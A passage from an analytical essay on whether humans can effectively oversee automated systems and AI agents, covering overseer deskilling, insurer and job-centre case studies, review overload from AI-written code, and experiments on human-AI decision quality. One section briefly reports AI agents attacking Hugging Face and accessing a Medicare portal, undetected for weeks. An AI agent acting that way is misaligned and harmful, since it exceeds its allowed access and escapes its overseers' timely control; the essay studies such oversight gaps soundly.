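Some weaker evidence suggests that people can learn while using AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Nearly 37 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and a developer who has built something in an unfamiliar language may not know how much of it she could build or check alone. It would still be wrong to conclude that using AI always prevents learning. The results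 fit the idea that people learn from the parts of the work they still do.

### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim about agents, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A person who lets an agent do the work has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and doubt what she is told.
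2. Abilities that she no longer exercises weaken.
3. She needs those same abilities to oversee the agent.
4. So the longer she oversees it, the worse she becomes at overseeing it.

Observation supports step 1. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which developers who oversaw coding agents became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review.

For step 2 they rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Less connectivity during a task may show only that the person had less to do, and it isn't evidence that she can't do the task tomorrow. There is some evidence for this step, but not much, and it is stronger for people learning something new than for experts.

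Step 3 is plausible, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz gives it some support because it tested debugging and code reading. But being able to do the work isn't the same as being able to spot someone else's mistakes, so the two abilities may decline at different rates.

No direct evidence supports step 4. None of the studies above tracked agent supervisors for months and measured whether they caught fewer errors at the end than at the start. Mitchell and colleagues infer this step from related findings, which is reasonable in a position paper.

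Another problem with the slogan is that it confuses the effect of overseeing with the effect of delegating. If the caseworker worked out every claim before looking at the software's answer, she would be overseeing it and practising at the same time, but she would still be doing her whole old job and the office would save nothing. Automation is worth buying only if she can check the software's answers without first working out every claim herself, and if the argument is right, that kind of oversight damages her skill.

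### Who will supervise next?

The caseworker has a skill to lose, because twenty years of deciding claims taught her what an odd file looks like. Her successor will start as a supervisor in an office where the software already decides the claims, without having done the work that trained her. Mitchell and colleagues worry that users may never develop the foundations of expertise, and that an organisation may eventually have nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

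The change would be slow. If one caseworker in twenty leaves each year and every replacement starts as a supervisor, half the staff will never have decided claims by themselves after about fourteen years. Suppose these newcomers, working alone, would be right on 65 per cent of claims instead of 80. With software that is 95 per cent accurate, they would disagree with it on about 365 claims in 1,000 and be right on only 33 of those. They would have to be about ten times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one before their overrides fixed more errors than they caused, compared with 4.75 times for experienced caseworkers.

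The office might not notice any of this, because the letters still go out and its accuracy figures, which mostly reflect the software's work, look the same. Measuring that accuracy also requires the skill that is being lost, since somebody has to work out the correct answers for a sample of claims. If the only people available learned the job by watching the software, they may mark its habitual mistakes as correct.

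People do learn to judge work they have never done. A building inspector may never have worked in construction, and a restaurant critic need not have run a kitchen. Judging is partly a separate skill that an employer can teach with worked examples and known errors. The less experienced Norwegian doctors are also a mildly hopeful case, because they were still learning when the software arrived and showed no loss afterwards. But they kept doing examinations, while the caseworker's successor would not do the casework.

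Competitive programming suggests that some people keep practising when they don't have to. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website that doesn't enforce any ban on AI, and links them to two international contests that supervise entrants in person and forbid AI. The results are consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside their own practice and excluding people who used it instead of practising. The study infers AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt, which could also reflect talent. Still, an employer could similarly test new supervisors without the software. The contestants had a strong reason to practise, though, because they wanted to win. A trainee caseworker would need some other reason, since giving four hundred approvals a day doesn't provide one.

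### When checking is easier than doing

Deskilling does little harm if checking a claim takes much less skill than deciding it unaided. The difference in skill depends on the task.

A formal proof states every step in a language strict enough for a computer to check. Lean, one of the programs for this, relies on a small core that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose an AI system searches for weeks and produces a 10,000-line proof. The core can check every line, regardless of who or what wrote it, so the supervisor doesn't have to read the proof, understand how the system found it, or be good at finding proofs.

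The supervisor still has to read what the system proved. Suppose the office asked for a proof that a program sorts any list of claims by date, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in date order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that. She has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same claims as the input. This takes some training and a clear idea of what the office wanted, but she reads a few lines instead of 10,000.

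A long-term policy forecast is hard to check without redoing the work. Suppose a ministry's software gives an 80 per cent probability that cutting housing benefit by a tenth will leave homelessness no higher in ten years' time. The supervisor can check the arithmetic and the data, but to judge whether the software gave the right weight to future rents, migration and interest rates, she has to make her own forecast.

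She can't wait for the result either, because the ministry has to decide now. If homelessness does rise, that won't refute the forecast, which put the chance of a rise at one in five. Nobody will know what would have happened without the cut.

A long record of ten-year forecasts would help her judge the software, but it would take about twenty years to build, and the ministry would surely have replaced the software by then. The ministry would need about thirty results to tell whether forecasts given an 80 per cent chance come true 80 per cent of the time or only 60 per cent, if it accepts a 5 per cent risk of rejecting good software and a 20 per cent risk of passing bad software. At three forecasts a year, making thirty takes about ten years, and the last result arrives ten years later. Short-term forecasts build up a record faster, and a good short-term record is some evidence of general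 ability, but accurate forecasts of next month's rents don't show that the software can forecast a decade ahead.

Assessing a benefit claim involves both kinds of work. Adding up income from three jobs is much like checking the proof, if the payslips are genuine and belong to the claimant. Deciding whether two people in one flat live together as a couple takes judgment, and a caseworker who has never had to decide it may not see why the software's answer is wrong. Explanations helped in the maze experiment because they made the task more like checking the proof, and there may be no explanation that could do this for the forecast.

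### Laypeople in charge of experts

Even where checking is hard, people without expertise seem to control experts all the time. A health minister who can't read a scan runs a system that employs radiologists. Company directors oversee engineers, and judges choose between medical witnesses who contradict each other. Perhaps the caseworker could likewise control software she doesn't understand.

Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that the law should let company directors rely on their subordinates, "whether human or algorithmic", as long as the directors have good-faith reasons for confidence in them. He points out that nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator's sums by hand.

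But these laypeople control experts without following their reasoning. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed the evidence a novice can use, including whether other experts agree, the expert's interests, and how often the expert has been right. Ministers, directors and courts also depend on their power to punish, and on sharing ordinary human reasons for acting with the people they oversee. Some of these supports carry over to software much better than others.

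Using rival experts to check each other works only in part when the experts are programs. A court hears a witness for each side, and each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. An office could run two programs and examine the claims on which they differ, but their agreement is weak evidence if both learned from similar data. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Human experts are more independent, but the succession problem threatens their supply.

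The threat of sanctions, such as losing a medical licence, makes human experts careful before anything goes wrong. Software has no licence or career to protect, and although an office can threaten to end the supplier's contract, it can do so only over errors that somebody finds.

Of the ways a layperson can check an expert, relying on shared human reasons works least well with software. A minister can ask an adviser whether she would accept the policy for her own parents, and may learn something if the adviser hesitates. An adviser who has misread a column of figures will usually stop when it implies that 40,000 people live in one flat, because she knows that is impossible. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background made a mistake no dog breeder would make. A layperson can count on human experts to catch most of their own absurd errors, but with software she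 may have to catch them herself, including kinds that nobody has thought to look for.

Track records carry over better than the other supports, and software even has an advantage, because an office can test it on 10,000 old claims overnight, which no minister can do with an adviser. A track record also justifies the accountant's trust in her calculator, which has added correctly countless times in a subject that doesn't change. Fagan suggests that a director might meet her duty with minimal effort, for example by making sure that tax software is up to date. That seems too easy, because an update shows only that the software is new, and tax law, unlike arithmetic, changes every year.

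A minister can control her experts by appointing them, setting their aims and replacing them when the results are bad. She does not check each scan. The head of the welfare office could control the software in the same way, by commissioning tests and changing suppliers, but the caseworker, who sees one claim at a time, can do neither.

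## Whether a supervisor has the time and authority to intervene

The caseworker can at least reject the claim in front of her, but she needs enough time to judge it, a button that stops the refusal, permission to press it, and some confidence that she won't lose her job for doing so. An employer can withhold any of these without changing the software. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the phrase "human in the loop" for hiding such matters, including when a person can intervene and whether it makes any difference. The best-documented cases come from American health insurance and Polish job centres, and involve much simpler programs than today's agents.

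### Seconds per claim

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to check each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the program sent the claim to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at a time took only 10 seconds.

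According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in January and February. If she had done nothing else for about 40 eight-hour working days, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. At the average speed, all of them would have taken her about 40 hours. By comparison, the welfare caseworker with 400 claims a day has 72 seconds for each.

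Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

Nobody has shown how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, but at least one PXDX denial was. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency, and an independent doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna itself estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal. HealthLeaders reports that the article prompted a committee of the House of Representatives to investigate. Cigna members also sued in California, and the company called the case "highly questionable", according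 to The Hospitalist.

### A one per cent allowance

Having time does little to help a supervisor intervene if her employer punishes her for disagreeing with the system. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages nursing-home care for older Americans on private Medicare plans. Its program, nH Predict, compares each patient with 6 million earlier patients in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. A case manager follows the patient's progress and can recommend a longer stay, but a company doctor makes the final decision.

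Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022 the combined stays of a manager's patients had to be within 3 per cent of the days the program predicted, and in 2023 within 1 per cent. Under the 2023 target, if the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them.

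One case manager showed the reporters a list of 27 patients, including a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder and heart failure, for whom the program predicted 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, the total would be 459 days, and the 1 per cent allowance would be less than five days shared among all 27, which one case of pneumonia could use up. The old 3 per cent target would have allowed almost 14 days.

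An aggregate target is less crude than a limit on each patient, because one patient's early recovery can offset another's late one. But the target is fair only if the predictions are right on average for that manager's patients, and NaviHealth had published no study of their accuracy. The allowance also isn't adjusted for how often the program is wrong. A case manager who has used it up must either miss her target or give up a justified extension, however well she can tell when the program is wrong.

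Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Other former employees said managers questioned whether people who kept asking for extensions needed retraining. In 2021 staff complained that the company's doctors had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of these doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

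NaviHealth formally had two layers of human oversight, case managers and doctors. The case managers knew the patients but couldn't make the decision, and at least one doctor who could make it apparently didn't always read what the case managers had written.

UnitedHealth said NaviHealth did not use the program to deny care or encourage employees to do so. It said that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria, that the 1 per cent target was one of several performance measures, and that managers didn't apply it to individual patients. The documents leave little doubt that the target existed. The evidence about how managers enforced it is weaker, because it comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous.

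Healthcare Dive reports that a lawsuit in Minnesota followed STAT's investigation, and that UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit. Medicare's regulators had already told insurers that from 2024 they must base these decisions on the individual's circumstances and not on software that doesn't account for them.

### One override in a hundred

Clerks in Polish job centres had explicit permission to disagree with a program, but they hardly ever did. From 2014 the program sorted unemployed people into three groups, using 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help someone could apply for, and people in the third group, about 30 per cent of the total, could expect very little help. The Ministry of Labour intended the result as advice, and the software let the clerk accept or refuse it.

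According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks overrode the program in just under one in 100 cases. They rarely intervened mainly because they lacked the time to consider each case in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision.

A low override rate alone proves little, since a clerk should rarely overrule a program that is nearly always right. This program doesn't seem to have been that good. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The rate may also miss some disagreement. Clerks had to fit what people told them into preset answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who chose an answer to get someone into a particular group would not have needed to override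 the result.

Fear of blame can stop a clerk from overriding a program she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she thinks the probability that it has made a mistake is p. If she accepts a wrong result, she gets a little blame, k, because she followed the computer like everyone else. If she overrides a correct result, she gets more blame, K, because the mistake is entirely hers. A clerk who wants only to avoid blame will override when p is greater than K/(K+k).

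If K is nine times k, she has to be more than 90 per cent sure. In the earlier example of software with 95 per cent accuracy, the caseworker's suspicions were right 51 per cent of the time, so with these penalties she would let every suspicious claim through. Most clerks presumably also care about the claimant, which lowers the threshold, but the employer has still given them a reason to ignore good evidence.

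In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the profiling program used. This formal objection, which did not concern whether the clerks could control the program, led the government to abandon profiling in 2019.

### More code than people can read

All three employers could have given their staff more time or freedom. When a machine's output grows quickly, even a willing employer finds it harder to give staff enough time to check it. Software companies are a useful test of this because they record who reviews what. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product.

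*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests made at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

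The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The pull requests were longer too, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total tripled, these percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, they imply roughly the following:

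| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, which suggests that people will do only a limited amount of this work alongside their own. Nearly all the extra code went through with a silent approval or no human review. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, though a reviewer who approves silently may have read the code and found nothing wrong.

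The best evidence against this worry comes from the same study. Programmers did not undo a larger share of merged changes, and within two weeks of an AI-written change its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality, though they warn that their measures miss many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain. Software now reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests, up from about 19 per cent, and it may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. If so, the product may be safe because of the automated review, not because of the people who approved the changes.

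This is one company, with no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but less clear pattern in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how colleagues treat AI-written code. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. It was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so automation can explain only part of their low rate.

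Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

When output rises, an employer can give people more time to review it, but only up to a point. Suppose each engineer spends a tenth of her week reading colleagues' code. If everyone's output doubles and she reads just as carefully, she needs a fifth of the week. If output rises tenfold, she needs the whole week and has no time left to direct the agents that write the code.

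Reviewing individual actions is even harder. A developer with ten agents, each taking an action every 20 seconds, would have 1,800 actions to review an hour. Even if she did nothing else, she would have two seconds for each, not much more than Cigna's doctors spent, and approval fatigue would add to the difficulty.

### Finding out afterwards

A supervisor can also find out about a problem too late to stop it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI's agents had also accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the company did not learn of it until August, at least a month later.

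Stopping a machine takes as long as the supervisor needs to notice a problem and decide what to do, plus the time the machine needs to stop. Engineers can make the last part very short, but, as Wiener saw, an off switch doesn't help if the supervisor notices the problem too late. In the Hugging Face case, a button that stopped every agent within a second would have made no difference, because OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week too late.

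The two incidents show that long delays in detection can happen at a leading AI company, which presumably understands its agents better than most of its customers do. OpenAI later paused some of its training, but by then it could only prevent further incidents. Two incidents are too few to establish how long detection usually takes, and the known cases are likely to be the slow ones, because the public will probably never hear about an agent that a company catches misbehaving within a minute.

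The welfare office would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a rule change makes the software wrongly refuse one claim in 50, and the first successful appeal takes 60 working days, the software will have sent out 480 wrongful refusals by the time the caseworker learns of the error, even if she has full authority to switch it off that day.

### Is this just bad management?

A manager could object that most of this is bad management and is weak evidence about whether people can control machines. Cigna could have hired more doctors. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. NaviHealth could have dropped its target, and the Polish ministry could have promised that no clerk would suffer for an honest override.

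The Polish evidence supports the objection quite well. AlgorithmWatch found that clerks in different local offices used the same program very differently. In many offices the program's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely on software too much. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape how well frontline staff can oversee a program. Limits on human attention alone would not easily explain why the offices differed so much.

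So these cases don't properly test the strong version of the argument, that nobody can control a superior system by supervising it. The employers never gave their supervisors a fair chance to intervene, and PXDX wasn't obviously superior to a doctor who had read the file.

The weak version of the worry is that appointing a supervisor isn't enough to secure control, and bad management is part of the evidence for it. The failures at Cigna count as evidence because they followed from the reason for automating. They would be poor evidence if they had been accidents that any competent manager would have corrected.

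Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests than to deny them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost almost $3.6 million, more than Cigna would have saved by denying them, so the saving depended on the doctors not reading the files. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and was "not efficient".

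Other employers may face a milder form of this. Those who automate to save labour have a reason to keep supervision cheap, and those who automate for consistency have a reason to discourage overrides. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from above can make it rational for a supervisor to rely on the software. The paper is an opinion piece, but the NaviHealth documents fit its argument well. Some employers will still pay for real supervision because errors are expensive or a regulator requires it, and the weak version allows for them.

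Good management is not enough when a machine acts faster than anyone can notice and judge what it is doing, or produces so much that checking it would take more people than the work once did. Hiring 78 doctors solves Cigna's problem, but extra supervisors cannot stop an action that is over before any of them understands it. For such actions, the strong version of the worry holds for live supervision, though someone may still control the machine by limiting beforehand what it can do.

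## Whether human review improves decisions: the measured results

Suppose the welfare office fixes everything a good manager can: the caseworker now has ten minutes for each file and can overrule the software as often as she likes without being penalized. Her review could still leave claimants worse off than the software alone would. Finding out requires comparing three sets of decisions on similar claims: those she makes alone, those the software makes alone, and those she makes with the software's help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) found that governments that require human review rarely cite evidence that it works.

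*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes "human augmentation", where a person with a machine does better than the person alone, from "human-AI synergy", where the pair does better than either alone. A supplier can truthfully claim augmentation even if its software would do better without the caseworker. To know whether her review is worth having, an office also needs to know how well the software does alone. Researchers often don't measure this. In a later review of experiments with generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found this measurement for only 171 of 1,955 results.

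How often people override a program doesn't show whether their review improves decisions, because it doesn't show who was right. Polish job-centre clerks overrode their program in fewer than one case in 100. In Kentucky, judges had to consider a tool's recommendations from 2011. The tool recommended release without money bail for 90 per cent of defendants, but the release rate rose only marginally, to 35 per cent, before falling back.

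Two caseworkers can override the software equally often and have opposite effects on accuracy. In the invented example from earlier, with the 95 per cent software, the fairly discerning caseworker overrides 43 decisions in 1,000. She corrects 24 errors and introduces 19, so five more claimants get the right answer. A colleague who disagrees with the software on the same 230 claims, but picks 43 of them to override by drawing lots, would correct about 7 errors and introduce about 36, so about 29 fewer claimants would get the right answer.

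### Predicting who will come back to court

Much of the evidence against human review comes from American bail decisions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial, and many courts give the judge a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again.

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment in which 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made 13,850 predictions of this kind. Each person read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released, so Green and Chen could check the predictions against what happened. A random group also saw a risk tool's prediction. These participants earned more for accurate answers and could have matched the tool by copying it, but their predictions were less accurate than the tool's. The more confident people were, the worse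 they tended to do. Their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

Participants also used the tool differently depending on the defendant's race. When it suggested a higher risk than they would otherwise have given, it influenced them 25.9 per cent more strongly if the defendant was black. They were also 36.4 per cent more likely to rate the risk above the tool's score for black defendants. Green and Chen later ran similar experiments on lending. The abstract of a talk on both sets of experiments, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, adds that seeing a risk score made participants more averse to risk. A score can therefore change people's goals as well as their beliefs.

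The experiment had two weaknesses. Its participants were laypeople, and the profiles they saw contained only the five facts the tool had used, plus race and gender. Because participants had almost no information that the tool lacked, the experiment tested human review where it was least likely to help.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score and a recommendation but made the decision themselves. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to the NBER's summary.

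Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 70 with the lowest scores. Comparing misconduct rates without this adjustment would have been unfair, because a strict judge who releases few people will see little misconduct even if she is bad at predicting which defendants will commit it.

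But she had jailed some of those 70, so they had no chance to miss a hearing. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges had released people much like those whom strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used the records of the people released to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if freed.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent relative to the mean. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. The 10 per cent who beat the tool did so on both accuracy and fairness.

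The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to have come from facts the tool didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they were much more likely to detain other defendants who looked low-risk.

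The main number depends on an estimate of what jailed people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several estimation methods, so this dependence probably doesn't invalidate the finding. A more important limitation is that bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. This favors a tool built to predict that risk, and the result may not apply to decisions with several aims.

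Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation that fits the results is that judges risk less from a mistake when they have followed a recommendation, much as following the program protected the Polish clerks.

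### A biased adviser

Reviewers are supposed to catch unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

Beforehand, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. About a third chose without help. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned users of the generic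 AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. People were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discriminatory choices. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias: Germans and Italians each preferred people of their own nationality.

In an early account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while in a later summary (2025) it stressed that they followed fair and unfair advice equally. Both can be true if overseers seldom followed either AI and did so at about the same rate. In either case, they did not treat good and bad advice differently, which is the purpose of a reviewer.

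Hiring someone to add up numbers is not much like hiring an accountant. The payments also complicate the result, because participants earned more when the people they chose performed well, and the generic hiring model was more accurate in the researchers' own checks, at 91 per cent against 85. Following the discriminatory advice was therefore probably more profitable. Real employers also reward results. In follow-up interviews, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

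### Call workers and a broken score

The best evidence for human review comes from an accident at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that searches the county's records and gives each family a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk families, workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

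Because of a fault, the software read some inputs as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals and compared both sets of scores with what the workers had done.

The workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores they had seen. They investigated 66 per cent of the families that the tool marked for near-automatic investigation, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among families shown with a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those who should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, since the agency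 opened a case after a home visit for more than half of the underscored families they investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The tool did influence the workers, who investigated 58 per cent of the highest-risk families before they had it and 71 per cent afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The workers had heard the call or read what the caller said, and they could still open the county's records, which had the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. And the tool gave no reasons for its score; seeing reasons might have dissuaded the workers from looking at the records themselves.

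The study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these mattered. Many of the errors were small. The "correct" score is only what the tool would have calculated without the fault, and a working tool can still be wrong about a child. Even so, this is better evidence than a laboratory can easily provide, because nobody could ethically show hotline workers false scores about real children deliberately.

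In 2022, a second team, Cheng and colleagues, published an analysis of racial disparities in the same county. After the county sent them corrected data, they reran it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The corrected data cover 35,697 children referred after the county began using the tool, plus an earlier period for comparison.

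| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, but the gap was nearly the same as before the tool was introduced.

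The comparison with the hypothetical tool is also questionable. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating every child it labelled high-risk, which is 58 per cent of all the children, whereas the workers investigated fewer. A stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap. The number of investigations probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since black children would have been investigated 36 per cent more often than white children under the tool alone, compared with 16 per cent more often under the workers.

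The corrected data reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent. In the second, the workers using it were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that the workers' standard for a good outcome differs from the tool's, so scoring workers on the tool's predictions measures them against a goal they aren't pursuing.

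Hospital records avoid some of this difficulty. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used them in a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The sample included 4,681 families, and the teams could consult the tool's score for a randomly chosen set of them. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams carried out no more investigations overall.

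The teams did not achieve this simply by sending investigators to the families with the highest scores. A family may have a high score because of events ten years ago that another visit would do nothing about. The teams' written notes suggest that having the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could discuss what had changed at home. The benefits were greatest in the complicated cases.

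This study has the strongest design of any here, but it compares people who have a tool with people who don't. The tool never decided alone for any group of families, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool alone would have done worse than the teams with the tool, but this estimate requires more assumptions than the 21 per cent figure. The tool was also a fairly simple statistical model, very unlike current AI.

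### The average over hundreds of experiments

In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported the three figures needed. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

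People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, an organisation would have made better decisions by using only the stronger of the two.

The average hides a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment in the review illustrates this neatly, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

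| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. The override threshold rises as the machine improves and falls as the person improves. For both reasons, review tends to do harm when an organisation automates because the machine is better.

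Newer models do not seem to have changed the overall pattern. The 2026 review covers only generative AI, and almost none of its 420 papers were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure looks worse than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may not be real.

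This result warrants some caution. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models tested must be older than those now on sale. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary enormously between experiments, so a hospital or a software company can't use the average to predict what would happen there.

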